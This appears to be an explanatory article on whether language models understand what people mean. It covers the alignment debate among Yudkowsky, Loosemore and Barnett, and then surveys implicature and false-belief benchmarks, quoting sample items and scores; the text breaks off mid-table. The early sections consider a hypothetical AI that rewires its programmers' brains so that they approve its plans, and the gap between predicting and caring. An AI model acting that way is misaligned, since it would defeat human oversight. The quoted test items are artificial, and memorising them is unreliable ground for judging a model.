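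Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, doubted in a comment that the idea would ever matter. He said it would be shocking if people accepted such a large loss of usefulness for safety. He also doubted that it would make AI much safer, arguing that if an AI behaves well only as long as it doesn't think about people, something is deeply wrong with it and will probably cause trouble in another way.

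Both pages are by Yudkowsky. AISafety.info's *What is "Do what I mean"?* credits him with the hierarchy, and Arbital's *By Editor* index lists the other page under his name.

### Loosemore's objection

In *Debunking Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation* (about 2014), Loosemore argued that the scenarios of Yudkowsky and his colleagues were incoherent. In one, an AI with the goal of making people happy forcibly rewires their brains. Most people would think anyone who suggested this was insane, and Loosemore saw no reason to call the same suggestion intelligent when it came from a machine.

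Loosemore thought that programmers could prevent such disasters by making the AI check with people before it acts. Yudkowsky had objected to this idea, saying that an AI whose goal was to satisfy its programmers might alter their brains so that they approved of everything. Loosemore answered that an AI that has to check its plans with people would have to check that plan too. He argued that it would skip the check only if its designers had ranked efficiency above everything else, and they could easily rank it lower.

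He thought the problem was that the scenarios assumed a machine that reasons from exact statements, takes its goals literally and never doubts a conclusion. He preferred designs in which many small elements adjust to one another until they settle on something that fits the whole context, with goals handled in the same way as beliefs. He wrote that no literal-minded machine had come anywhere near human intelligence, whereas the world's roughly seven billion people were all examples of the kind of system he preferred.

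Loosemore was right that the first AI systems with broad abilities wouldn't reason from exact statements. Language models are neural networks and are very sensitive to context. His argument about goals is less convincing. If an AI checks with people before it acts and treats their answer as final, its designers have succeeded in making it care about what people want. MIRI's writers agreed that such an AI would be safer, but disagreed with Loosemore about how hard it would be to build. Pointing out that an intelligent machine would *know* that people object to having their brains rewired doesn't settle that disagreement.

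### The argument over GPT-4

By 2023, GPT-4 could explain why someone who wants her mother out of a burning building wouldn't want her thrown from a window, and when users asked it for help, it usually did what they meant. The researcher Matthew Barnett argued that year that this should change the minds of Yudkowsky, Soares and Bensinger about how hard it is to make AI safe.

Barnett said they had expected it to be hard to produce an explicit function that people could consult to find out how good or bad an outcome was. He didn't accuse them of believing that AI would fail to understand human values. An AI could understand our values perfectly and still not provide such a function, because it might lie or refuse to answer. But anybody could ask GPT-4 whether an outcome was good, and Barnett thought its answers were approaching the standard of an average person's judgement. He cited a 2017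 talk by Soares about the cartoon in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron and it floods the room. Soares had called this a fairly realistic picture of AI. Barnett didn't expect GPT-4 or its near successors to make that sort of mistake.

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He had stressed the complexity of wishes because all of it would have to go into what the AI wants, and getting it into what the AI can predict was the easy part. He compared that part to finding smooth ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would help but wouldn't solve the main problem. Another reply to Barnett was that a program could always have learned what is good by dialling a random telephone number and asking, and nobody had thought that this would make AI safe.

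Some of Barnett's supporters questioned whether the distinction between predicting and caring applies to a system like GPT-4. It acts by producing text, so if it predicts a helpful answer and prints it, it has also given a helpful answer. Barnett stressed that GPT-4 carried out people's intentions in practice rather than just knowing about them. His opponents could answer that good conduct in a system with little ability to pursue long-term plans doesn't show how a much more powerful system would behave. GPT-4 had also been instruction-tuned, so its behaviour can't show what text prediction alone had achieved.

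Much of the disagreement was about timing. One critic told Yudkowsky that nobody doubted he had expected a superintelligence to understand people, and that the dispute was about what would happen before superintelligence. Other critics cited an old remark of his that getting an AI to understand human language was a very hard problem. In the same passage he wondered whether an AI with a plan to rescue someone's grandmother from a fire would know to mention that the plan destroyed her music collection. A model like GPT-3 could already have supplied the information that people care about such things.

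Bensinger conceded that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted that AI would reach the language ability of GPT-3 or GPT-4 so early, for instance before it could match people in general scientific ability. He thought this was a reason to revise some of their expectations about AI, but not their view that making AI safe is hard, which he said had never depended on AI being bad at language.

Their older writings largely support his claim. Years before there was a system to test it on, they assumed that an advanced AI would understand people, and they distinguished this from caring about what people want. But they pictured understanding arriving with superintelligence or shortly before it, and it came to a fair degree in systems that were much less capable in other respects. One participant in a related debate said the order surprised him. He had thought that AI might first learn to pursue goals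 in games and simulated worlds and later acquire a broad knowledge of the real one, but language models acquired that knowledge first.

Researchers with no stake in MIRI's arguments were surprised too. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who went to work on AI safety at OpenAI in 2022, has said he did not foresee what larger networks and more computing power would do. He remembers thinking it naive when the inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted, decades earlier, that human-like AI would arrive once computers were powerful enough.

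## Tests of whether models grasp what a speaker implies

Andreas's experiments were about what sort of person had written a text. Researchers have also tested directly whether models understand hints, by showing them a short exchange and checking if they can tell what a speaker meant. Models have improved a great deal since the first of these tests, but researchers have written harder ones.

### How the tests work

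Most of the tests are multiple choice. Each item gives a situation, something a person says in it and several interpretations, only one of which the person intended. Hu, Floyd and colleagues (2022), in *A fine-grained comparison of pragmatic language understanding in humans and language models*, used items of this kind. In one of them, Nate is on his way out of the house, and his wife points to a full bag of rubbish and asks, "Are you going out?" The options for what she means are:

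| Option | Type of answer |
|---|---|
| She wants Nate to take the rubbish out | Intended meaning |
| She wants to know Nate's plans | Literal meaning |
| She wants Nate to bring his friends over | Distractor based on a loose association |
| She wants Nate to spend more time with the family | Distractor based on overlapping words |

A model that chooses the answer that she is asking about Nate's plans has picked up the literal meaning but missed the request. If it chooses the answer that she wants his friends to visit, it may just be connecting words that often occur together. Researchers can therefore use the wrong options to see what kinds of mistakes a model makes as well as how often it makes them.

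Researchers can get a model's answer by comparing the probabilities it gives to "1", "2", "3" and "4" as the next token. This also works for base models, which might otherwise respond to a question with more questions. Random guessing among the four options gets 25% right.

### The first results

*The Goldilocks of Pragmatic Understanding* (Ruis, Khan and colleagues, 2022) tested models on 600 exchanges in which an indirect reply means yes or no. In one, Esther invites Juan to a party and he says he has to work. The researchers gave most models two versions of a sentence describing the exchange, one ending "which means no" and the other "which means yes". A model was right if it gave the correct version a higher probability, which is close to the task base models learn in training. The researchers couldn't see the probabilities of ChatGPT and GPT-4, so they told them to write "yes" or "no"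 instead. Random guessing scores 50% with either method.

| | No examples | Five examples first |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (base) | 57.7% | 68.7% |
| Cohere 52B (base) | 58.5% | 65.1% |
| Cohere 52B (instruction-tuned) | 60.2% | 75.4% |
| ChatGPT | 72.1% | 73.9% |
| GPT-4 | 81.8% | 82.0% |

People averaged 86.2% on the test. Some of their apparent mistakes came from errors in the answer key or from exchanges that could reasonably mean either thing, so a perfect score isn't a sensible target. Ruis and colleagues concluded that training on text alone had not yet taught models to understand what speakers imply, though they thought it might in much larger models.

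Some items were much easier than others. In 47 of them, the reply's meaning depended on a word like "some", which nearly always suggests "not all". In 94 others, the reader had to work out the meaning from the situation, as when someone turns down a nightcap by saying they have to get up early. Most models did worse on the second kind, and so did people. GPT-4's lead over Cohere's tuned model came mostly from the first kind, and the two were about level on the second.

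Hu and colleagues ran a broader test, with 20 to 40 items for each of seven tasks: white lies, indirect requests, irony, metaphors, jokes, remarks that break one of Grice's maxims, and judging whether two sentences fit together. They compared seven models with 374 people. GPT-2, the only base model, did no better than chance. The best models, including OpenAI's text-davinci-002, scored close to people on some tasks but did poorly on jokes, irony and broken maxims. Text-davinci-002 chose the right punchline only 55% of the time.

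Text-davinci-002 made mistakes similar to people's. When either was wrong, they usually chose the literal meaning and rarely a distractor, though the model chose the literal meaning more often than people did. With jokes, its wrong answers tended to be funny endings that had nothing to do with the setup, such as a shop assistant squirting cream in a customer's face. It had apparently learned that a joke should end with something silly.

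The researchers then removed the stories and left only the remark and the question. Scores on irony fell most, for both people and models, which makes sense because "It is so pleasant here" sounds sincere unless you know that the speaker's children are fighting. Scores on indirect requests and metaphors fell much less, so a model can get many of those right without considering the speaker's situation. When the researchers instead shuffled the words or sentences of the stories, the models still did reasonably well on everything except metaphors. This is a reason to doubt that the models were following the stories closely, since a model might detect irony just from "fighting" appearing near "pleasant".

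### How much comes from prediction alone

Cohere made one of its two models in the table by instruction-tuning the other, so comparing them helps show the effect of tuning. After five examples, the tuned model scored ten points higher than the other, so tuning clearly helped. But the examples had raised the tuned model's own score by 15 points. Ruis and colleagues found that examples with randomly chosen answers helped it just as much as correct ones, so it was mostly learning to answer yes or no. A low score can mean that a model hasn't understood the task, which is especially likely for a base model because it hasn't been trained to follow instructions.

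Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *The Pragmatic Mind of Machines*, repeated the test on newer base models, without examples:

| Base model | Correct |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 175B (2022 result) | 57.7% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 63.8% |
| Qwen3 4B | 69.5% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 71.7% |
| OLMo-2 32B | 75.5% |

OLMo-2 7B has a twenty-fifth as many weights as GPT-3 and did about as well as ChatGPT had. Ruis and colleagues had estimated that a base model like GPT-3 would need 642 billion weights to match people, if the trend continued in a straight line. Better training on more text achieved much of that improvement in a far smaller model. The conclusion that prediction alone doesn't teach models to understand indirect replies is therefore out of date. However, the exchanges have been public since 2020, so newer models may have seen them in training. Newer training text may also include conversations with chat assistants,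 in which case these base models aren't learning only from human writing.

Yu and colleagues also wrote an open-ended test. In one example, someone asks a colleague, "Are you going to the gym?" The colleague might reply that they've been slacking off lately and need to catch up, or say, "Do I ever do anything else on a Friday?" Both replies mean yes. The model has to explain what the speaker means by each reply and why someone might prefer it to the other. GPT-4.1 then marks the explanation out of ten by comparing it with one that GPT-4o wrote and people checked.

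Base models with 7 or 8 billion weights averaged about 6, and models given both instruction tuning and preference training generally scored 8 or more. In direct comparisons, GPT-4.1 preferred the fully tuned OLMo-2 7B's explanations to its base model's 89% of the time. Instruction tuning alone helped less consistently. It improved the 7B model, but GPT-4.1 preferred the 32B base model to its instruction-tuned version 57% of the time. *PUB* (2024), a benchmark covering several kinds of implied meaning, similarly reports that instruction tuning helps small models but makes little difference to large ones.

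Fully tuned models have had a lot of practice writing explanations that people like, so some of their advantage may be in explaining what a speaker means rather than working it out. Human raters broadly agreed with GPT-4.1's judgements, but a well-written answer would impress them too. The comparisons suggest that prediction teaches a model a good deal about what speakers imply, and that tuning makes this knowledge easier to use and may add to it.

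### Questions that carry another message

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, 2026) keeps a question the same and changes only the situation. A father who asks his daughter "Have you done your homework?" while she is playing a game is telling her to stop. A panicked student who asks her classmates the same question is admitting that she hasn't done hers. The wrong answer options are meanings the question could have in other situations, so the question alone doesn't reveal the right one. For example, a timid guest asks a host sitting by an open, draughty window, "Don't you feel cold?" The right answer is that the guest wants the window closed, and the wrong ones include an offer to turn on the heater.

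GPT-4o generated most of the questions and all the situations for the test, and 62 people chose the interpretations they thought most likely. Arai and Ren kept the 819 items on which at least four out of five people agreed, then picked 400 hard ones:

| Model | Correct on the 400 hard items |
|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 67% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 64% |
| GPT-5, GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 | 62% |
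| GPT-4.1 | 61% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 60% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 58% |
| GPT-5 Mini, Qwen2.5 72B | 56% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 45% |

People averaged about 89%. (In their introduction, Arai and Ren give GPT-4o 76% on the hard items, so the exact figures need some caution.)

Part of this large gap comes from how Arai and Ren selected the items. If at least four in five people agree on every item, and the majority's answer counts as correct, people will almost automatically average at least 80%. Arai and Ren also chose many of the hard items because people had disagreed with the answer GPT-4o had assigned when it wrote them. Across all 819 items, GPT-4o scored 82%. A score of 60% is therefore weak evidence of how often a model misunderstands ordinary questions.

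The models often err by reading too much into a question. In one item, an older child confidently asks a younger sibling who is struggling with heavy groceries whether they need help carrying them. People took this as a kind offer, but a model interpreted it as "You clearly can't handle that by yourself." In another, a parent who had ignored a child's request for louder music sheepishly asks for the volume to be turned down. People took this as a simple request for less noise, but a model interpreted it as an apology for not considering the child's love of music. Text-davinci-002 would more likely have erred by taking the words literally.

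### Hints that the speaker takes back

A speaker can cancel an implicature, as when the friend with the exam adds that they'll come for just one drink. *Evaluating Communicative Belief Updates in Large Language Models via Implicature Recognition* (Spinoso-Di Piano, Dankers and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models revise their interpretations when this happens. In one of its 271 items, someone offers to help, and the other speaker replies that a third person was looking for a hand with something, which suggests that this person could use some help. The other speaker then adds that the third person must be done by now.

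The researchers asked models whether the implied statement was true, before and after the speaker took it back. To succeed, a model had to think the statement more likely true than false at first, and then think it less likely than before. The hardest items came from recordings of real telephone conversations:

| | Invented exchanges (144) | Real conversations (50) |
|---|---|---|
| People: noticed the hint | 91% | 78% |
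| Best model: noticed the hint | 81% (GPT-5.4 Thinking) | 60% (Llama 3.3 70B) |
| People: noticed it and revised | 90% | 72% |
| Best model: noticed it and revised | 76% (Qwen3 32B Thinking) | 40% (Qwen3 32B Thinking) |

On real conversations, every other model noticed the hint less than half the time, which is worse than guessing. But the comparison with people isn't quite fair. People rated how likely each statement was on a seven-point scale, and the researchers counted a person as noticing the hint if they rated the statement above their own average. A person could do that without thinking the statement more likely true than false, but a model had to judge it more likely true to be counted.

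GPT-5.4's failure to adjust its answers may come partly from the test method. It kept the same answer in 96% of cases when the speaker's next remark was irrelevant, but adjusted its answer correctly in only 32% of cases when the remark strengthened or cancelled the hint. The researchers estimated its probabilities by asking each question ten times. If it answered "true" all ten times, the estimate was already 100%, so no later remark could raise it.

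A further experiment casts doubt on many earlier results. The researchers deleted the conversations and asked the models only whether the implied statements were true. Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B still got every answer right on the items where "some" suggests "not all". It's usually true that not all shops or people do a given thing, so a model can pass such items without interpreting what anyone said. The models had weaker prior beliefs about the invented exchanges, and a model that relied only on such beliefs would have no basis for revising them when the speaker took back a hint.

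### Silence, faces and gestures

People also answer without words. *Unveiling the Limits of Large Language Models in Inferring Pragmatic Meaning* (Eo and Lim, 2026) tested models on written conversations in which the reply was only an ellipsis for silence, an emoji for a facial expression, or a gesture described in brackets. In one, someone asks for help moving house at the weekend, and the other person's silence is meant as a refusal.

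| | Spoken hint | Wordless reply |
|---|---|---|
| People | 99% | 91% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 94% | 76% |
| OpenAI o3 | 96% | 73% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 70% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 94% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 82% | 46% |

Across all the models, gestures were easiest, at 67%, and silence was hardest, at 45%. More than half of the errors were answers such as "A is asking a question, and B is not responding to it." This is true, but it doesn't interpret the silence, and the models had been told to choose the best account of the underlying intent. Only about 11% to 23% of the errors were misreadings such as taking silence to mean yes.

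The larger models, especially o3, did considerably better when they were first shown a few worked examples. As with the yes-or-no replies, this suggests that they had partly misunderstood what sort of answer Eo and Lim wanted. Silence in a text conversation is also hard to interpret because the other person may not have seen the message. Eo and Lim told the models to assume that both people were taking part in good faith, and the four models they retested without this instruction all did worse.

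### Whether it helps to think first

Asking a model to reason before answering has had mixed results, though it might be expected to help, since Grice's reader works out what the reference letter means one step at a time. On the yes-or-no replies, step-by-step reasoning raised GPT-4 from 82.0% to 86.5%, level with people. GPT-4 needed reasoning to get one exchange right, in which someone asks if there is a bus to the station and hears "You can't rely on it", which implies that there is one. But reasoning lowered the score of an earlier OpenAI model, text-davinci-001, by seven points. It also lowered GPT-4o's score on wordless replies by more than 30 points, because the model's reasoning often led to a literal description. Having to explain their answers made little difference to how most models did on the hard questions in *DRInQ*.

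What the model reasons about seems to matter more. Arai and Ren prompted models to interpret people charitably, to avoid reading in too much, or to consider the question, the situation and the speaker's intent in turn. With such prompts, GPT-5 Nano's score on the full set of items rose from 41% to 73%, and the prompt about intent helped most. Larger models' scores hardly changed, perhaps because they already reasoned in a similar way.

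Park, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PRAGREST*, trained models to consider what else the speaker could have said, as the listener does in the rational speech act model. Their method has four steps:

1. The model writes its own practice questions about implied meaning, then discards the half it is least confident are good.
2. A prompt tells it to answer by comparing what the speaker said with what they might have said if they had meant something else.
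3. The researchers keep the answers that the model itself judges correct, and train it to give them without the prompt.
4. They train it further by rewarding answers that it judges correct.

The researchers gave it no human-labelled examples and no help from a stronger model. For comparison, they trained another copy in the same way but with a general instruction to think about what the speaker meant. These are the results for Qwen3 14B:

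| Test | Before | General reasoning | Comparing alternatives | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues' items | 81.7% | 84.6% | 85.8% | 86.4% |
| Yes-or-no replies | 82.7% | 84.3% | 86.5% | 86.2% |
| Metonymy | 71.8% | 76.2% | 80.3% | 80.0% |

(Metonymy is referring to something by the name of something associated with it, as in "the White House denied it".) Comparing alternatives did better than general reasoning on all three tests, but on the first two the difference could be luck. On Hu and colleagues' items, literal readings fell from 30 to 15 and missed intentions from 40 to 22, while conclusions that went beyond the evidence didn't become rarer. This is what one would expect, because thinking of other things a speaker might have said can correct a model that is too literal, but helps less with one that reads too much into a remark.

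Qwen3 14B wrote and marked its own exercises, so it must already have had much of the ability it needed. But its developers had already tuned it, so that ability may not have come from prediction.

### Familiar items and new ones

Public test items end up on the internet, and so may end up in training data. The most recent study, Cao, Korhonen and Liu (2026), in *PILAPS*, makes it possible to compare old items with newer ones. It reuses Hu and colleagues' items and adds 60 based on dialogue from the sitcom *The Big Bang Theory*, covering the three tasks that models had found hardest. Averaged over jokes, irony and broken maxims, the English scores were:

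| Model | Hu and colleagues' items | Sitcom items |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.6% | 86.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 86.1% | 70.6% |
| Qwen3 32B | 74.7% | 50.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 67.9% | 40.6% |

Gemini chose the right punchline for all of the older jokes, compared with 55% for text-davinci-002. Across all seven older tasks, Gemini scored 97.5%, well above the 86.4% that Park and colleagues calculated for people on the team's selection of the items. Gemini's higher score could mean it had already seen the answers, but the people were also told to answer as quickly as possible, so their score probably understates what they could do.

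Memorised answers to the older items may be only part of the reason every model did worse on the sitcom items. When Cao and colleagues adapted the older items into Chinese, changing names and idioms where necessary, Gemini still got 94.7%. The sitcom's scripts are also online, and the right answer to each of its jokes is the original punchline. If Gemini were relying on memory, it should have done especially well on the jokes, even with the characters' names changed, but they were its worst category, at 78%. The sitcom conversations may be harder to follow.

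Scores also depend on whether a model is allowed to reason. Cao and colleagues switched off or minimised the models' built-in reasoning, and Qwen3 8B got 67% on the yes-or-no replies. Park and colleagues let the same model reason, and it got 80% on a similar set before any extra training. The two studies also used different prompts, so reasoning may not account for the whole difference, but either score alone would be misleading about what Qwen3 8B can do.

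None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026. The newest models tested were Gemini 3.5 Flash, DeepSeek V4 Flash and GPT-5.4, and the newest in the study of wordless replies were o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Even with its reasoning minimised, Gemini 3.5 Flash got 86% on the yes-or-no replies, the same as the average person in 2022, so that test is no longer very informative about the best models. The tests using sitcom jokes, real telephone conversations and wordless replies are still useful, although models not yet tested on them may do considerably better.

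## Tests of whether models track what other people believe

To understand the friend who hasn't heard that the exam is off, a reader has to keep the friend's beliefs separate from the facts. Most tests of hints don't require this, but the false-belief task, a standard test in psychology, does. Researchers have given many versions of it to language models.

### How the task works

In *Do Large Language Models know what humans know?*, Trott, Jones and colleagues (2022) used stories like this one. Sean puts his book in a box and goes to the kitchen. While he is away, Anna moves the book to a basket. Sean comes back to carry on reading. The story ends with the unfinished sentence "Sean thinks the book is in the", and the correct next word is "box".

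The book is really in the basket, so a reader who knows only where it is will get the answer wrong. The reader has to work out what Sean believes from what he has and hasn't seen, which is why psychologists treat the task as a test of theory of mind. But a reader could also get it right by always naming the place where the book started. Trott and colleagues therefore wrote a second version, in which Sean watches Anna move the book before he goes to the kitchen, so the right word is "basket". Across the two versions, a reader who always picks the first place, or always the second, gets half the answers right.

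They also asked two control questions about where the book was at the start of the story and where it was at the end. Someone who gets these wrong has lost track of the story, so their answer about Sean is poor evidence of whether they understand beliefs.

Even with these controls, the task also measures abilities other than theory of mind. For example, people can fail because they have trouble ignoring what they themselves know. The task also covers only part of theory of mind, since passing it provides no evidence that someone could work out what Sean wants or feels.

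### GPT-3, Kosinski and Ullman

Trott and colleagues tested whether language alone could teach the ability to track what other people believe, since children might learn about beliefs partly from hearing people talk about them. They wrote 12 new stories, each in 16 versions, and compared the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the two places. GPT-3 was right 74.5% of the time, compared with 82.7% for people, although it had processed more text than anyone encounters in a lifetime. They concluded that exposure to language may explain only part of the human ability.

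The difference between GPT-3 and people depends on which participants are counted. Trott and colleagues excluded 513 of their 1,156 participants for getting a control question wrong. Before this exclusion, 73.1% of those who named one of the two places were right, slightly below GPT-3's score. Excluding them was reasonable because three-quarters of the wrong control answers named neither place, which suggests that people weren't paying attention. GPT-3's score also doesn't come purely from text prediction, because the model tested, text-davinci-002, had received some instruction tuning.

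In 2023 the psychologist Michal Kosinski reported much stronger results. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, can't see inside it, and reads the label. GPT-3.5 gave a probability of 100% to "popcorn" as what she would see when she opened the bag, and 99% to "chocolate" as what she believed was inside. In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and goes to school. While he is away, Mark moves the cat to a box. GPT-3.5 gave a probability of 98% that John would look for the cat in the basket.

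Keller and Eisenmann explain that a research assistant who didn't know Kosinski's hypothesis wrote 40 new tasks for the study, so that models couldn't have memorised them. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) reports that GPT-4 solved 75% of them in the version published in 2024, about as many as six-year-old children. *Large language models are able to downplay their cognitive abilities* gives apparently earlier figures of 35% for GPT-3.5 and 90% for GPT-4. The exact scores varied, but GPT-4 was clearly a large improvement over GPT-3.5.

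Kosinski argued that we must either accept that the models have theory of mind or conclude that these tasks don't measure it, even in people.

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, took the stories about Sam and the cat and made small changes that reverse the right answer:

| Change to the story | Right answer | GPT-3.5's answer |
|---|---|---|
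| The bag is transparent | Popcorn | Chocolate (95%) |
| Sam can't read | Not chocolate | Chocolate (98%) |
| A friend Sam believes has told her it's popcorn | Popcorn | Chocolate (97%) |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | Popcorn | Chocolate (87%) |
| The cat's containers are transparent | Second container | First container (94%) |
| The cat is on the containers, not in them, and John looks around | Box | Basket (97%) |
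| Mark phones John to tell him he'll move the cat | Box | Basket (97%) |
| The question is where Mark thinks the cat is | Box | Basket (99%) |

When the story with the transparent bag ended by mentioning what Sam loved eating, GPT-3.5 correctly rated "popcorn" more likely, by 58% to 36%. Ullman had at first reported a wrong answer here too, and traced the difference to an accidental double space in the text. An extra space has no bearing on what Sam believes, so even the right answer is weak evidence that the model tracks beliefs.

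Ullman thought that a few failures like these should outweigh a high average. If a machine answers a hundred simple multiplication questions correctly but fails completely on 213 × 261, its average is 99%, but it probably hasn't learned to multiply. He also rejected Kosinski's claim that we must either credit the models with a theory of mind or discard the tests. When we judge whether someone has a theory of mind, we consider how they are probably producing their answers, so a test that is good evidence about a child can be poor evidence about a program.

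### Replies to Ullman

*A Systematic Review on the Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025) includes a passage in which Kosinski points out that Ullman picked two of the 40 tasks Kosinski had used. The objection is fair if the question is how often models fail, but it is less relevant to whether GPT-3.5 had a general method for working out beliefs, because such a method should have succeeded on at least some of the eight changes.

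In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and Bergen (2024) changed the stories one step at a time to find where models went wrong. In the transparent bag story, models often failed to infer that someone who sees the bag will recognise what is inside. Keller and Eisenmann report that stating such facts explicitly removed many of the errors. So some of the failures come from not knowing enough about plastic bags rather than from being unable to represent a belief. The other failures are harder to explain this way, because a model needs no special knowledge of bags to infer that Sam remembers what she put in one.

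Strachan, Albergo and colleagues (2024), in *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans*, gave the altered stories to 757 people, who also failed half of the alterations. Ullman had assumed that people would find the changes trivial. Hu, Sosa and Ullman note that the models still did considerably worse than people.

The wording may have misled both. In the story with the phone call, Mark tells John that he is going to move the cat, but the text later states that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. Hu, Sosa and Ullman add a reason drawn from Grice, which is that readers expect writers to mention only what matters. A child watching a puppet scene can ignore the label on a bag, but a reader told that Sam read the label may assume it affected what she thought. Someone good at working out what writers mean could therefore be more likely to make this mistake.

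### A wider set of tests

Strachan and colleagues compared GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Meta's Llama 2 70B with people on five kinds of test. About 50 people took each test, and each model took it in 15 separate chats. On the ordinary false-belief task, people and models all got nearly everything right, including on newly written stories, so memory of published stories can't fully explain the models' scores. GPT-4 did better than people at recognising irony, understanding hints and explaining stories involving things like misdirection.

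The exception was a test about faux pas. In one story, Jill has just put up new curtains, and her friend Lisa says they are horrible and hopes Jill will get new ones. The question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new, and the correct answer is no. GPT-4 could explain why Jill would be hurt, but it usually answered that the story didn't provide enough information about what Lisa knew. Of 349 answers from the GPT models, only two said the speaker had known. When the researchers asked instead whether it was *more likely* that Lisa knew or didn't know, GPT-4 was right every time. It could infer what Lisa probably believed, but its original answers were too cautious.

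Llama 2, the weakest model on most of the other tests, beat people on this one, while another model failed it despite making the right inference. The correct answer to the key question is always that the speaker didn't know, so a model that tends to assume ignorance will score well without needing to infer what the speaker knew. Strachan and colleagues varied how likely it was that the speaker knew, and concluded that Llama 2's advantage was an illusion.

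GPT-4 also didn't outperform people on every broad test. Keller and Eisenmann report that it scored about ten percentage points below people on *ToMBench* (2024), a collection of questions written from scratch about beliefs, desires, emotions and other mental states.

### What a pass or a failure is evidence of

Hu, Sosa and Ullman argue that much of the dispute arises because some researchers ask whether models give the same answers as people, while others ask whether models reach those answers by the same computation. Most of the positive results concern the answers, while researchers who alter the stories are usually trying to study the computation.

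They compare this with the mirror test, in which an animal with a red dot on its forehead sees its reflection. If the animal touches its own forehead, it seems to recognise itself. An engineer could build a robot that passes by raising its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot. Nobody would conclude that the robot recognised itself, or that the test was useless for animals.

A model can pass a false-belief task without tracking what anyone believes. If Anne leaves her fork in the kitchen and someone moves it to the bedroom, a model may predict that she will look in the kitchen because forks are usually in kitchens. Developers may also train a model on examples that earlier versions got wrong, and it will then pass those examples even if it has no general method. Pang, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Do large language models have a theory of mind?*, recommend ruling out such explanations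 one by one, especially learned associations, as researchers do with animals.

If understanding is an ability, a model can have it without thinking like a person, but the model must still answer correctly when the story changes. Passing many unfamiliar variations therefore supports the thesis that prediction leads to understanding much more strongly than passing the standard version, which is only weak evidence. Failing the variations suggests that the model relied on the story's usual form, unless people fail them too. Neither result settles whether an *ideal* predictor would track beliefs.

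People may be using shortcuts too. A rule such as "people look for things where they last saw them" gives the right answer to both versions of Sean's story, and an adult could apply it without thinking much about Sean's mind. If people usually do this, a model that does the same is no worse than they are, but the standard task is then poor evidence that either has a rich theory of mind. Some mechanisms may not be specific to reasoning about minds. In *Language Models Solve a Classic Theory-of-Mind Task*, Sahin, Webb and Frankland (2026) found that models partly rely on a general ability to detect a mismatch with reality, which they also use for questions about outdated photographs.

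What people do when a shortcut fails matters more than whether they use one. The rule that people look for things where they last saw them would give the wrong answer if Anna had messaged Sean that the book was somewhere else. A listener who can switch to considering what Sean has learned would still know where he will look.

### What base models can do

Most of the dispute was about tuned models that outsiders couldn't examine. In *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026) used the stories from 2022 to test 41 models that anyone can download, many of them base models. In 14 of the 41, the model's probabilities changed reliably with what the character had seen. The average score was 56.4%, not much better than guessing.

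OLMo 2 13B had the best score, 74.5%, matching GPT-3's 2022 score with less than a tenth as many weights. Its base and tuned versions led the sample. Across all 41 models, neither instruction tuning nor the amount of training text made a significant difference to accuracy, but accuracy rose by about eight percentage points with each tenfold increase in weights. These results are some of the best evidence that prediction alone can teach a model to take account of what a character knows. They also show that many models trained this way learn to do so poorly or not at all, though most of the 41 were small by current standards.

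Models may have learned another habit from the way people use the word "think". Trott and colleagues noticed that models were more likely to expect a mistaken belief after "John thinks the book is in the" than after "John looks for the book in the", and then found the same tendency in the human answers. This makes sense because people often say that someone "thinks" something when they suspect it's false. The effect in people was well within the range for the models, so the statistics of language could account for it. The effect of what John had seen was larger in people than in any of the models.

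*Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026) used shorter items to rule out shortcuts. In one, Anna paints a cup blue, Ben paints it red, and Carol sees Anna but not Ben, so Carol should think the cup is blue. The researchers varied who painted last, so a model that just repeated the last colour would be wrong half the time. Three models with about 3 billion weights were unreliable or relied on the order, while three with 7 billion got the items right in either order. The stories are simple, but Ullman's criticism of the original tasks doesn't apply to them in the same way.

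Beliefs also change during real conversations, which makes them harder to track. In *Dynamic Theory of Mind as a Temporal Memory Problem*, Nguyen, Phan and Gonzalez (2026) had pairs of simulated speakers hold conversations in which one learns something. For example, Alex expects to book a restaurant table for the same day until the manager explains that the restaurant needs 24 hours' notice. Six models then answered multiple-choice questions about what the speakers believed at different points.

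The models were good at identifying what someone believed after the change but much worse at recalling what they had believed before. Poor recall of earlier beliefs also affects how well a system can interpret earlier remarks. Once the friend learns that the exam is off, the earlier "I have an exam tomorrow" makes sense only to someone who remembers what the friend believed when they said it. The best of the six models, Llama 3.3 70B, answered 63.3% of all the questions correctly, compared with 25% for guessing. None of the six was a leading model of 2026, and a language model wrote the conversations, so the results may not apply to current assistants talking with real people.

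### Predicting what someone will do, and acting on it

All these tests require a model to state or complete a belief. In ordinary life, people also use what they know about others to decide what to do. In *Position*, Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2024) call the first ability literal theory of mind and the second functional theory of mind. They argue that most tests measure only literal theory of mind, on the assumption that functional theory of mind comes with it, as it usually does in people.

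They showed the difference with rock-paper-scissors. A model played 100 rounds against an opponent that always made the same move, such as rock. A win was worth one point and a loss cost one, so a player who kept choosing paper would earn almost 100 points, while one who chose at random would average about zero. The researchers asked the model separately to predict the opponent's next move, and calculated how well it would have done by playing the best reply to its own predictions:

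| | Opponent's moves predicted | Points lost per round in actual play | Points lost per round if it had used its predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
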